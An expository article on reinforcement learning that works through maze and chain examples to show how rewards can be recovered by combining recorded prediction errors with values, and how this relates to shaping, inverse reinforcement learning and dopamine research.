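# Recovering reward from recorded values and prediction errors

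## Rewards, values and prediction errors

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It grew partly out of experiments on animal learning, and neuroscientists now use its mathematics to describe animals and people. One of its central methods, temporal-difference learning, goes back to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's work in the 1980s. A temporal-difference learner keeps an estimate of how much reward lies ahead and corrects it whenever things turn out better or worse than predicted. The mismatch that drives each correction is called the prediction error.

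A programmer can print out an artificial learner's prediction errors, and neuroscientists have recorded neurons whose firing looks much like them. The reward is often harder to observe, since nobody can look up which things an animal finds rewarding, or how rewarding they are. Whether an observer can infer the reward from a learner's internal signals depends on which signals are available, and prediction errors alone are not enough.

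### How a learner comes to value a state

Suppose a rat is in a small maze. Each trial begins in a start box with two exits. The left exit leads straight to a crumb worth 4 units of reward. The right exit leads into an empty corridor with a pellet worth 10 units at the far end. The trial ends when the rat reaches the crumb or the pellet.

The maze is a simple example of a Markov decision process. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) defines such a process by a few components. The states are the situations the agent can be in, which here are the start box, the corridor and the end of the trial. In each state the agent chooses an action, such as turning left or right, and the action leads, perhaps with some randomness, to a transition from one state to the next. The reward, r, is the number the agent receives on a transition, which is 0 for stepping into the corridor and 10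 for going from the corridor to the pellet. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. It keeps the total finite when a task has no end. Niv (2009) points out in *Reinforcement learning in the brain* that it also fits the preference of people and animals for earlier rewards. With γ at 0.9, turning left earns the rat 4 and turning right earns it 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the best policy is to turn right.

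Value, V, is the learner's estimate of the discounted reward still to come from a state. For a rat that always turns right, the correct values are 10 for the corridor, 9 for the start box and 0 for the end. These numbers hang together: the value of each state equals the reward on the next transition plus γ times the value of the state that follows (on average, if chance plays a part). Wrong estimates break this relation, and the prediction error, δ, measures by how much:

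δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

The learner then moves its estimate for the current state a fraction η of the way, where η is the learning rate:

new V(current) = old V(current) + ηδ

The rule doesn't require a map of the maze or knowledge of the odds. Niv explains that each visit to a state gives a new sample of what follows it, and that the estimates converge on the correct values if the learning rate shrinks over time.

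Suppose the rat starts with values of 0 everywhere, always turns right, and has a learning rate of one half. On the first run, the step into the corridor produces no error, the pellet produces an error of 10, and the corridor's value rises to 5. On the second run, the step into the corridor produces an error of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, although the rat hasn't reached the pellet yet. The pellet then produces an error of 10 − 5 = 5. After many more runs, the corridor's value is close to 10, the value of the position before it is close to 9, and both errors are close to 0.

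### Different rewards, the same errors

Learning is slow when the only reward lies at the end of a long path, so engineers sometimes add smaller rewards along the way. They call this reward shaping, and it can go wrong. The 2024 edition of *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* describes a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

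One kind of bonus is safe. Choose any function of state, Φ, and call it the shaping potential. Then add to the reward on every transition the amount

γΦ(next) − Φ(current)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding potential-based shaping to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that no other addition is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the environment. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape over the states. The agent gains extra reward by climbing and loses it by coming down, so it gains nothing extra by going in circles.

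In the sum of discounted bonuses along a path, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. As the path grows without end, discounting shrinks the last state's term to zero if the potential is bounded, and the sum becomes −Φ(start), as Jenner and colleagues show. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so the bonuses change every policy's return by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

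If the potential Φ in the maze is 2 in the start box, 5 in the corridor and 0 at the end, the reward for stepping into the corridor becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. The reward for the pellet becomes 10 − 5 = 5, and the reward for the crumb becomes 4 − 2 = 2. The total is then 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7 for turning right and 2 for turning left. Both totals are lower by 2, the potential of the start box, so turning right is still better by 5.

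The correct values have dropped as well, each by the potential of its state: the start box from 9 to 7, the corridor from 10 to 5. In general, if the reward gains γΦ(next) − Φ(current), value becomes V − Φ. Put both changes into the prediction error:

δ′ = [r + γΦ(next) − Φ(current)] + γ[V(next) − Φ(next)] − [V(current) − Φ(current)]

= r + γV(next) − V(current)

= δ

Every Φ cancels. The values don't have to be correct for this to work, so the result holds during learning as well as at the end, as long as the second learner's values are exactly Φ below the first's. The table follows two rats on their second run. The first rat works for the original reward and began with values of 0. The second works for the shaped reward and began with values of −2 for the start box and −5 for the corridor.

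| Second run | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on entering the corridor | 0 | 2.5 |
| Reward on reaching the pellet | 10 | 5 |
| Value of the start box beforehand | 0 | −2 |
| Value of the corridor beforehand | 5 | 0 |
| Prediction error on entering the corridor | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Prediction error on reaching the pellet | 5 | 5 |

The gap between the two sets of values never closes. Wiewiora proved this for Q-learning, a relative of the method above that keeps a separate value for each action in each state. He compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose values start higher by Φ. If the two have made the same corrections so far, the same next experience gives them equal errors and so equal corrections. Their corrections therefore stay equal for as long as they have the same experiences. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing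 actions depend only on the differences between the values of the actions in a state, so under these rules the two learners also behave identically.

Two learners that both start from 0 will show different errors for a while, but learning then opens the gap between their values. *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives that shaping shifts the values a learner settles on by exactly the potential, provided that the values are weighted sums of features and the potential is built from the same features.

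The argument also runs in the other direction. Suppose two learners with the same discount factor have rewards r₁ and r₂ and values V₁ and V₂, and show the same error on every transition. Setting the two errors equal and rearranging gives

r₂ − r₁ = γ[V₁(next) − V₂(next)] − [V₁(current) − V₂(current)]

which is a shaping term whose potential is V₁ − V₂. A complete record of prediction errors therefore narrows the reward down to one family, whose members differ by a shaping term, and cannot narrow it any further. Late in learning the record is especially unhelpful. A rat that has fully learned the right-hand route shows errors of 0 along it, and would do so if the pellet were worth 100.

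### What behaviour leaves open

The usual way to infer an agent's reward is to watch what it does. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell had in mind both natural systems and machines that learn from experts. Engineers use this approach when they cannot write down the reward they want. It can work at very large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

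An agent's behaviour does not uniquely determine its reward. A reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Doubling every reward does not change the optimal policy. Reward shaping is designed to change the reward without changing the optimal behaviour.

Watching an agent that sometimes makes the worse choice gives more information, because the frequency of its mistakes shows how close the options are in value. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out what can be learned this way in a standard model, where the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. In that model the rat turns right about 148 times for every left turn, because the right exit is better by 5 and e⁵ is about 148. The shaped reward produces the same ratio, since 7 − 2 and 9 − 4 are both 5. Kang states a general theorem, which he credits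 to earlier work in economics and machine learning, that two rewards give the same behaviour in this model exactly when they differ by a shaping term, averaged over the possible next states. Choices show which actions look better than others in the same state, but not how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from what follows.

Economists often deal with this by fixing the reward of one action in every state in advance. For example, in a classic model of when to replace a bus engine, the modeller supplies the payoff from replacement and estimates the rest. This makes the answer unique, but it relies on a payoff the modeller chose rather than one inferred from the bus company's decisions. Recording prediction errors would not help to choose a potential either, because the same change in the reward leaves both behaviour and errors unchanged.

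### Reading reward from the brain's prediction errors

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine neurons in the midbrain broadcast a temporal-difference prediction error. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80 percent of the neurons in the original macaque experiments fitted this description. They fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted reward, fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and did not react to a fully expected reward. Later experiments repeated the finding in other species but also found many dopamine signals that do not fit it, so researchers still disagree about whether to amend or replace the hypothesis.

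If the hypothesis is even roughly right, researchers might be able to infer the brain's rewards from its prediction errors. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) suggest this in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of ways neuroscience could help make AI systems safe. They want to know the mathematical form of the brain's reward function, including the part that underlies social instincts, as a possible guide to the objectives of AI systems. One route they list is to infer the reward from prediction errors measured in the mesolimbic circuit, the dopamine pathway from the midbrain to the ventral striatum. They write that this might work "without the full machinery of inverse reinforcement learning".

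Recovering reward from neural recordings is appealing when the experimenter does not hand out the reward. Mineault and colleagues give the example of young songbirds, which memorise a tutor's song and then practise it. Their dopamine neurons fire in bursts when the bird's own song comes out better than expected and fire less when it comes out worse. The bird gets no juice or seed for singing well, so the reward exists only inside the bird, and the neurons are one of the few places to look for it. The roadmap argues that all rewards are ultimately internal in this sense, even those triggered by a drop of juice.

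According to the roadmap, a full solution would still have to deal with the mixture of signals in the mesolimbic system, their dependence on the animal's internal state and their change over time. Other passages explain why each of these matters. Reward seems to have many components, among them food, water, sleep and affection, so a recording may combine errors that belong to different rewards. Water is rewarding to an animal only until it has drunk enough, so the same sip in the same place can carry two different rewards. What a person finds rewarding also shifts between stages of life, so recordings made years apart may not describe the same reward function.

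Even a perfect recording would not be enough to identify the reward. The shaping result implies that for any reward that fits the measured errors, each choice of potential gives another reward that fits them equally well. Mineault and colleagues list identifiability, the problem of several answers fitting the same data, among the obstacles to inferring the brain's objectives, but they do not analyze it for prediction errors.

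Errors drive changes in value, so an observer who knew the learning rate and had recorded every error since learning began could add up the corrections to find how far each value had moved. The observer would still not know the starting values, and by Wiewiora's theorem a shaping potential can imitate a difference in starting values. With an adult animal, no one has a record of the early errors either.

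Prediction errors alone don't reveal the level of the values. The two rats in the table show identical errors, but before the second run one values the corridor at 5 and the other at 0. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) notes that, in reward learning generally, a second source of data can sometimes remove an ambiguity that the first leaves. For behaviour, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a theorem that a policy together with a given value function is compatible with only one reward. How much more could an observer work out about the reward by recording the rats' values alongside their errors?

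## The subtraction that recovers the reward

An observer who records both the values and the errors can work out the reward on every transition. Moving the two value terms in the definition of the prediction error to the other side leaves the reward alone:

r = δ + V(current) − γV(next)

The last two terms are the drop in value across the transition, with the next state's value discounted. The recovered reward is the error plus this drop.

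On the second run, the formula gives a reward of 4.5 + 0 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 when the first rat enters the corridor and 4.5 − 2 − 0.9 × 0 = 2.5 when the second rat does. At the pellet, it gives 5 + 5 = 10 for the first rat and 5 + 0 = 5 for the second. These are the rewards the rats received, although their errors were identical.

The subtraction is only algebra, so the observer doesn't need to know the odds of each transition or assume that the rat chooses well. Inverse reinforcement learning does require the observer to assume a model of how rewards lead to choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any such model will be partly wrong for people, because the real link between preferences and behaviour is too complex. To use the subtraction, the observer must instead assume that the recordings contain the learner's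 error and the values that went into it.

The prediction error compares the learner's own estimates, which may be far from the true values (Kim, Malik and colleagues, 2019, *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*). Suppose a rat values the corridor at 100 when its true value is 10. On reaching the pellet, the rat has an error of 10 − 100 = −90, and the formula gives −90 + 100 = 10, the correct reward. An observer who used the true value instead of the rat's estimate would get −90 + 10 = −80.

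The observer also has to read the current state's value before the learner updates it, because the learner computes the error from the old value. On the first rat's second run, the pellet raises the corridor's value from 5 to 7.5. An observer who reads the value after this update gets a reward of 5 + 7.5 = 12.5 instead of 10. In general, a late reading adds ηδ to the recovered reward.

The formula returns a number for any two signals, so a believable answer doesn't prove that the signals were the right ones. Real recordings come in unknown units, and the recorded value may not be the one the learner uses. For now, we assume the observer has neither problem.

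### A chain in which every error is zero

The subtraction is most useful when the reward can't be inferred from the errors alone. For example, a chain of states, A → B → C → end, might have a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 10 on the last step. The correct values are 10 for C, 9 for B and 8.1 for A. A learner that has found these values has an error of 0 on every step. The reward can't be inferred from the learner's behaviour either, because it has no choices to make.

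Adding a shaping potential of 5 at B and 0 everywhere else raises the reward for the step from A to B by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, lowers the reward for the step from B to C by 5, and leaves the last step's reward unchanged. Shaping lowers each state's value by its potential, so the value of B falls from 9 to 4, while A and C keep their values.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Value before the step, original | Value before the step, shaped | Error in both cases |
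|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| B to C | 0 | −5 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| C to end | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

We can tell which reward the learner has only from the recorded value of B. If it is 9, the first two rewards are 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 and 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If it is 4, they are 8.1 − 0.9 × 4 = 4.5 and 4 − 0.9 × 10 = −5. Both rewards depend on the value of B because B is the next state on the first step and the current state on the second.

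The observer needs to know the level of the value. Recording only how much better one action is than another in the same state would not help, because shaping leaves those differences unchanged, as it did in the maze.

The last step also depends on the value of the end, which is easy to overlook. In the chain, the end is worth 0 because nothing follows it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes a similar requirement for shaping: the potential must be 0 in every state where the task ends, or the guarantee about optimal policies fails. For a laboratory animal, however, the end of one trial is also the start of the wait for the next. If a rat values that wait at 2, and the recordings show an error of 0 and a value of 10 for C, then the last reward is 10 − 0.9 × 2 = 8.2. Assuming that the end was worth 0 would give 10 instead. The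 recording should therefore continue into the gap between trials to capture the value of the wait.

### What it means to remove the potential

Recording the values removes the ambiguity about the potential, but the recovered reward still includes any shaping bonus the learner received. For example, if an engineer trains a learner on the shaped chain, the subtraction returns 4.5, −5 and 10. The engineer may think of the task as a single reward of 10 with some help along the way, but no one could tell from those three numbers alone which part is the task and which is the help.

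Jenner and colleagues remove the potential in a different sense, by defining a rule that picks one standard reward from each family of rewards that differ only by shaping. This lets researchers compare rewards while ignoring shaping. Their rule would give the original chain and the shaped chain the same standard reward. The subtraction gives a different reward for each chain, because it recovers the specific reward the learner was trained on.

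The subtraction also distinguishes a shaping bonus from higher initial values, which can produce the same errors by Wiewiora's theorem. Suppose one learner enters the shaped chain with all its values at 0, and another enters the original chain with B at 5 and the rest at 0. Both have an error of 4.5 on their first step from A to B. For the first learner, the recovered reward is 4.5 + 0 − 0 = 4.5, which is the shaping bonus. For the second, it is 4.5 + 0 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, because the error came entirely from B's high initial value.

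Whether this distinction matters depends on why the observer wants the reward. Skalse and Abate point out that an observer who only wants to copy an agent's behaviour can use an inferred reward that differs from the agent's real one, but understanding what motivates the agent requires the real reward.

Mineault and colleagues, for example, describe a primary food reward, which comes from sensing calories and fat, and a secondary one, which comes from the mouth. They suggest that the brain might learn the secondary reward from taste and smell by temporal-difference learning. If a sweet taste is only a learned sign of calories to come, its appeal is part of the value, and the recovered reward at the moment of tasting should be 0. If the brain also generates a reward for sweetness itself, the recovered reward should be positive. In either case, an animal could seek out sweet food, and its dopamine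 neurons could respond to an unexpected taste.

### What the errors add to the values

At the start of learning, all the information about the reward is in the errors. A learner that enters the original chain with values of 0 has an error of 10 on the last step. With a learning rate of one half, the value of C before each of the next three runs is 5, 7.5 and 8.75, and the errors on the last step are 5, 2.5 and 1.25, so the value and the error add up to 10 on every run.

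This constant sum gives the observer a partial check. If the recovered reward for the same transition drifts as the animal learns, and the observer has good reason to think the reward itself has not changed, something is wrong with the recordings.

When the values are perfect and the world is predictable, every error is 0, so the reward equals the value of the current state minus the discounted value of the next. For a fully trained animal on a fixed route, recording the values would therefore be enough to recover the reward.

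Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, discuss experiments with probabilistic rewards, where prediction errors persist however long the animal trains. Suppose the last step of the chain gives a reward of 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. C then has a value of 5, and the drop in value on the last step is 5 on every run, which is the average reward. The error is 5 when the reward comes and −5 when it doesn't. Adding the error to the drop gives 10 or 0, so the observer recovers the reward the learner received on each run.

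Chance can also decide which state comes next. Suppose A leads to B half the time and to a dead end worth 0 otherwise, with B still worth 9. A is then worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. Moving to B changes the value from 4.05 to a discounted 8.1, so inferring the reward from the values alone would give a penalty of 4.05. The error on that step is +4.05, and subtracting the change in value from it gives a reward of 0, because the error came entirely from the lucky move to B.

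The same arithmetic applies to the classic dopamine responses to cues, rewards and missing rewards. Suppose a cue appears at a random moment and a reward of 10 follows one step later, until the experimenter withholds it once. Let the value be 0 while the animal waits for the next cue.

| Event | Error | Value before | Discounted value after | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cue appears | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
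| The predicted reward arrives | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The predicted reward fails to arrive | −10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| An unpredicted reward arrives | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An observer who has only the errors might mistake the cue for a large reward, the missing reward for a punishment, and the predicted reward for no reward. An observer who also has the values can correct all three mistakes.

### The formula in continuous time

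Brains don't move from state to state in regular steps. *A spiking neural network for active efficient coding* raises the same problem for artificial networks that communicate by spikes, where any steps are too short to be useful. The usual solution is to treat value as changing continuously. The reward then becomes an amount per second, and γ becomes the discount for a one-second delay.

To find the new formula, start with a very short step of length Δt. The discount over the step is γ^Δt, which is close to 1 + (ln γ)Δt, where ln is the natural logarithm. The next value is close to V + (dV/dt)Δt, where dV/dt is the rate at which the value is changing. Put both into the definition of the error, divide by Δt and let the step shrink. The result is

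δ = r + dV/dt + (ln γ)V

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, use this form to analyse how neurons in the striatum drive dopamine neurons in mice. Solving it for the reward gives

r = δ − dV/dt − (ln γ)V

γ is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and the last term adds to the recovered reward. This term accounts for how value grows while an animal waits for a distant reward. As the reward gets closer, a correct value rises in proportion to its size, like savings that earn interest. The last two terms then cancel, and the recovered reward is 0. If the value stays level and the error is 0, some reward must be arriving to make up for the missing growth.

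The recovered reward depends on γ, which the observer has to know. Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at 0.53 per second from how dopamine neurons responded to stimulation of the striatum with light. They cite one earlier estimate of 0.56 and another of about 0.9. If value stays at 10 and the prediction error is zero, a γ of 0.53 implies a reward of about 6.3 per second, and a γ of 0.9 implies about 1.1. The circuit model in *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc* discounts more steeply, with a time constant of 0.7 seconds. This corresponds to a γ of about 0.24, which would imply a reward of about 14 per second from the same recording.

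Some researchers also scale the value differently. Doya, in *Temporal Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space*, defines it as a weighted average of future reward instead of a discounted total. With τ for the time constant of the discounting, the error becomes r − V + τ(dV/dt), and the reward is

r = δ + V − τ(dV/dt)

On this scale, a value that stays at 10 with no prediction error means a reward of 10 per second, whatever the time constant. Each formula is correct for its own definition of value, but using it with the other definition gives the wrong reward.

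### Why short time steps make the estimate worse

Every recording contains some noise. Let σδ be the standard deviation of the noise in a reading of the error, and σV that of the noise in a reading of a value. If the noise in each reading is independent of the rest, the variances add up, and the second value counts γ² times because the formula multiplies it by γ:

variance of the recovered reward = σδ² + (1 + γ²)σV²

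When γ is close to 1, the values contribute nearly twice the variance of a single value reading. That may be tolerable when each step carries a large reward. Shorter steps contain less reward, but the noise stays about the same.

Suppose a learner receives 1 unit of reward per second, spread evenly over the steps, and γ is 0.9 per second. Each reading of an error or a value has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

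| Length of step | Reward in one step | Noise in the recovered reward (standard deviation) | Noise divided by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 | 0.168 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.1 | 0.173 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 seconds | 0.01 | 0.173 | 17 |

With steps of one second, the observer can see the reward clearly. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the noise is 17 times as large as the reward. The observer could average over repeated trials, but matching the precision of one-second steps would take about 100 trials with steps of a tenth of a second, and about 10,000 with steps of a hundredth. The noise would probably be worse in real recordings, because a neuron fires few spikes in a hundredth of a second, which makes its firing rate harder to estimate.

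The reward is hard to recover over a short step because the value hardly changes, which makes the reward a small difference between large numbers. Learning algorithms have a related problem. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) describes how, as the steps shrink, the value of taking an action approaches the value of the state itself, because an action that lasts only an instant changes very little.

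The observer can recover some of the lost precision by adding short steps together. Each noisy value reading between the first and last appears twice, first as the next value and then, with the opposite sign, as the current one. These readings cancel in a discounted sum, just as the intermediate potentials did in the maze. The sum of ten tenth-of-a-second steps therefore contains no more noise from the values than a single one-second step. The observer learns how much reward arrived during that second, but not exactly when. Noise in the prediction errors doesn't cancel.

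Noise that the two value readings share distorts the recovered reward less. If a slow drift in the equipment raises both readings by 1, the recovered reward for a one-second step rises by only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Fluctuations in the learner's own values don't distort the recovered reward, provided that they also enter the prediction error and the observer records them accurately.

Smoothing is another remedy. Doya warns that simple differences between successive values are sensitive to noise, and suggests comparing the current value with a running average of its past values. Campbell and colleagues smoothed the spike trains of individual neurons over about 50 milliseconds before plotting their firing rates. But smoothing also spreads a brief reward out in time.

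The observer has to smooth both signals in the same way. Suppose a cue suddenly raises the value by 6, which produces an error of about 6 and no reward. If the value recording lags one short step behind the error recording, the observer will calculate a false reward of about 6 followed by a false penalty of about 6. It is easy to introduce such a lag by accident, for instance by recording one signal from spikes and the other from a calcium indicator, a fluorescent molecule that responds more slowly.

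Averaging over trials can distort the recovered reward. Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing can increase much more for a positive error than it can decrease for a negative one. Niv and colleagues showed that when rewards are uncertain, averaging these uneven signals over trials should produce a gradual rise in activity, whose size depends on the learning rate. Researchers had seen such a rise in an experiment and interpreted it as a signal of uncertainty. An observer who added the rise to the values as if it were an ordinary prediction error would recover a reward that builds up through the trial, although the animal received nothing during that time.

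Artificial networks avoid most of these difficulties. Mineault and colleagues note that researchers can read a network's full activity without noise, whereas they generally need a powerful statistical model to estimate a neuron's underlying firing rate from a single trial. If an artificial learner's value and error are both available, the subtraction is exact up to rounding, however short the steps are.

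## What value recordings add to behaviour

The subtraction needs recordings of both values and prediction errors. An observer who sees the agent's choices may not need the prediction errors, because the agent's occasional mistakes show how its options compare in value. If the agent chooses in the way the observer assumes, knowing its values as well as its choices is enough to work out the reward.

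### One reward for every value function

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves this for entropy-regularised agents. Such an agent maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus in each state, equal to λ times the entropy of its choices there. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available actions, so a larger λ makes its behaviour more random. In the limit as λ shrinks to zero, the agent always takes the best action. The rat that turns right about 148 times for every left turn follows this model with λ at 1.

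Let Q(s, a) be the action value: the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of what follows. The agent's best policy, π, then satisfies

λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V now counts future entropy bonuses as well as future rewards. An action whose value falls further below the value of the state is exponentially less likely.

The theorem starts from a policy that gives every action some positive probability. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward makes that policy optimal and makes v the agent's value:

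f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(next)]

Here f(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, averaged over whatever may happen next, and E is the average over possible next states. To compute this second average, the observer needs the dynamics, meaning the probability that each action leads to each next state.

No other reward can fit, because the formula is the previous equation with Q written out and rearranged. The rest of the proof shows that an agent with this reward has v as its value. If its value is V, putting f into the equation for V shows that the gap V − v in each state is γ times a kind of average of the gaps in the states that follow. The largest gap is therefore no more than γ times itself, so it can't be positive. By the same argument the smallest gap can't be negative, so the gap is zero everywhere.

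In the maze, the log probability of turning left is −5.007 and that of turning right is −0.007. The table shows the rewards the formula gives for three choices of v, with the end of the trial worth 0. All three rewards produce the same behaviour.

| Value of the start box | Value of the corridor | Reward for turning left | Reward for turning right | Reward for reaching the pellet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
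| 9.007 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 7.007 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | −5.007 | −0.007 | 0 |

The first row is the original reward and the second is the shaped one. The start box is worth 9.007 instead of 9 because the entropy bonus adds slightly more than the occasional left turn takes away. In the third row the pellet is worth nothing and the rat simply prefers turning right. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly make this third choice, and so treat the agent as caring only about its next reward.

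Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The n state values supply the rest. In the maze there are three rewards and one free probability, so the observer needs two more numbers, the values of the start box and the corridor.

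Policy, dynamics and value therefore determine the reward without any error signal. The formula uses λ log π(a|s) in place of the prediction error in the subtraction. The two are equal on average for an agent whose values are correct. For example, turning left produces an error of 4 + 0 − 9.007 = −5.007.

The substitution fails while the agent is still learning. On its second run, the first rat values the corridor at 5. The corridor offers only one action, so the logarithm of that action's probability is 0 and the formula gives the pellet's reward as 5 instead of 10. The difference of 5 is the prediction error. The observer also has to know λ. Assuming it is 2 when it is 1 would put the reward for turning left at −1.007 instead of 4.

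Cao and colleagues show that an observer can also find the missing numbers by comparing two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics. Both policies must lead to the same f, which gives nk equations for the 2n unknown values. If the two settings differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere. Observing an agent with a deadline can also work, because its choices change as time runs out. This requires a reward that doesn't change over time, a known final payoff and sufficiently varied actions. In both cases, directly observing a reward or a value in a single state would determine the constant. When the two settings are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies can lead to large errors in the reward.

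### What each set of observations determines

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares sources of data by which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged. The table compares the observations covered so far in the same way. Every row assumes that the observer knows the discount factor.

| Observations | What they determine | What the observer must assume |
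|---|---|---|
| Policy | The average reward for each state and action, up to a shaping term | The agent is entropy-regularised and has finished learning; the dynamics and λ are known |
| Errors | The reward on each recorded transition, up to a shaping term | The signal is the learner's own prediction error |
| Value and errors | The reward on each recorded transition | Both signals come from the same learner in the same units, and the value is the one from before the update |
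| Policy and value | The average reward for each state and action | As for policy alone; the value is correct for that policy, includes the entropy bonus and is in the same units as λ |
| Action values and dynamics | The average reward for each state and action | The action values are correct and include later entropy bonuses; λ is known |

The first row depends on the agent making mistakes. A rat that never turns left reveals only that the right exit is at least as good as the left. Skalse and Abate show that, except in the simplest environments, an agent that always acts optimally doesn't reveal how its reward ranks the other policies.

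Only the two rows with errors give the reward on a single transition. Suppose a lever delivers either a pellet worth 10 every time, or a pellet worth 20 half the time and nothing otherwise. The average is 10 in both cases, so the policy and the values are the same, but the errors differ. They are 0 in the first case and either 10 or −10 in the second.

The last row comes from Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*. The Bellman equation computes action values from rewards, and they define an inverse operator that goes the other way:

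f(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(next)]

where V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) − λ log π(a|s) over the agent's choices. For a fixed policy, they prove that each set of action values corresponds to exactly one reward. In the maze, turning right has an action value of 9 and the corridor is worth 10, so the reward for turning right is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The observer doesn't have to record the policy separately, because the action values determine it.

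Garg and colleagues apply the operator to action values from a network trained to imitate an expert's behaviour, not to recorded ones. On a simulated hopping robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. Kang shows that the demonstrations fix only the differences between the action values in each state, not their level. Only a penalty on large rewards in the training objective selects the level. The high correlation is therefore evidence that the penalty suited the robot's task, but it might not suit another. Recorded action values would fix the level with data rather than a penalty.

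Garg and colleagues also apply the formula to single transitions, using the value of the state that actually followed. The resulting estimates are right on average, but each one mixes reward with the luck of which state came next, as in the earlier example where state A leads to B only half the time.

### Learning reward and value separately

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to separate reward from value using behaviour alone. Their method trains an imitator to copy an expert, and at the same time trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the expert's transitions from the imitator's. The discriminator gives each transition a score made of two learned functions, g and h:

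score = g(current) + γh(next) − h(current)

It then estimates the probability that the transition came from the expert as

exp(score) / [exp(score) + π(a|s)]

where π is the imitator's policy. The imitator learns to produce transitions that the discriminator takes for the expert's. Once it succeeds completely, the discriminator can do no better than answer one half every time, which means that the score equals log π(a|s).

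In a deterministic environment, an expert with λ = 1 has log π(a|s) = r + γV(next) − V(current). The score has the same form, so Fu and colleagues hope that g will recover the reward and h the value. But at this point the score contains only information that was already in the expert's policy. If g can depend on the action, any h fits the policy equally well, because g can be chosen to compensate. They therefore require g to depend only on the state.

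Assuming that the reward depends only on the state helps because it limits which shaping terms can be added. The shaped reward must still be the same for every action in a state, so the potential must be equal in all the states that the agent could reach from there in one step. If these equalities link every state to every other, the potential is the same everywhere and shaping changes the reward only by a constant.

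Kang lists four conditions for this argument. The true reward must depend only on the state, each action in a given state must always have the same outcome, the links between states must connect them all, and training must reach its exact optimum. The argument extends to uncertain outcomes only if the agent's actions change the odds in enough different ways. Cao and colleagues had already found a gap in the original conditions. If each state offers only one action, chance may still link all the states, but the agent never makes a choice, so its behaviour gives no information about the reward.

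The links can also fail in a world with many choices. Suppose an agent alternates between daytime and night-time states. With γ at 0.9, adding 9 to every daytime reward and subtracting 10 from every night-time reward does not change its behaviour, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

Our maze breaks the first condition because the reward for leaving the start box depends on the exit. A reward that depends only on the state must be the same for both exits. If it is 0, the crumb is worth nothing, and the pellet must be worth 5 ÷ 0.9, or about 5.6, to explain why the rat prefers the right exit by 5. This reward fits the rat's behaviour perfectly but is wrong about both foods. Cao and colleagues show that some policies don't fit any state-only reward, which would alert the observer to the mistake, but the rat's policy does fit one. The observer would have discovered the mistake by recording the corridor's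 value as 10.

### What removing the potential is worth

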